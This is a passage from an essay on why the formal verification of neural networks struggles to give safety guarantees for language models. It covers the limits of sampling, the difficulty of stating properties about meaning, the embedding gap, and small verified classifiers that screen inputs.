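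Sampling can miss rare failures. If 10,000 random prompts produce no unsafe answer, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still give about 300,000 unsafe answers in that time. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the rate under attack could be far higher.

### Nobody can write down the property

All these proposals need a precise statement of what to prove. For ACAS Xu, an expert can write one as a few inequalities. For a language model, the natural requirement is something like "never help anyone build a weapon", and nobody knows how to express that as a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. This seems to me the most serious objection, because neither a better solver nor a network that is easier to verify would resolve it.

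The first difficulty is defining the input set, which could be all sentences that mean the same as a given one. If each of 20 words has five interchangeable versions, that set already contains about 10^14 sentences. Ladner and Althoff avoid listing them by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a continuous region. But the region also contains points between words, which no text can produce, and synonyms aren't always interchangeable. In one of their examples, replacing a word shifted the apparent topic from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture. *NLP verification* (2025) calls this mismatch between regions of embeddings and meanings of sentences the "embedding gap". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) likewise says that an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning is still missing.

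Specifying the output is no easier. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of the paraphrases they tried. A verifier of next-token robustness would have to report all of these as failures, yet many may be harmless, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways. It could also miss harmful answers, since they can begin with the same word as harmless ones. A property of the whole answer would have to cover hundreds of runs of the network, each depending on the tokens chosen before it.

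Developers could train a second network to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and verify the two networks together. The competition's image generators are already set up this way, with a property that compares the requested distance with the distance a second network estimates from the generated image. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, so the property can hold even if both are wrong about how far away the vehicle looks.

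*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible even for models with billions of parameters. That is plausible for properties that people can state exactly, such as the stability of an output under rounding errors. For properties that depend on meaning, the most practical use so far involves much smaller networks. The competition's sentence classifiers recognise, for example, when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, and their proposers suggest using them to screen the inputs of larger systems. The verified part has 4,000 parameters, and a separate language model supplies the embeddings. Each proof covers a box around rephrasings that the proposers generated in advance, so a new way of asking the question may fall outside it.
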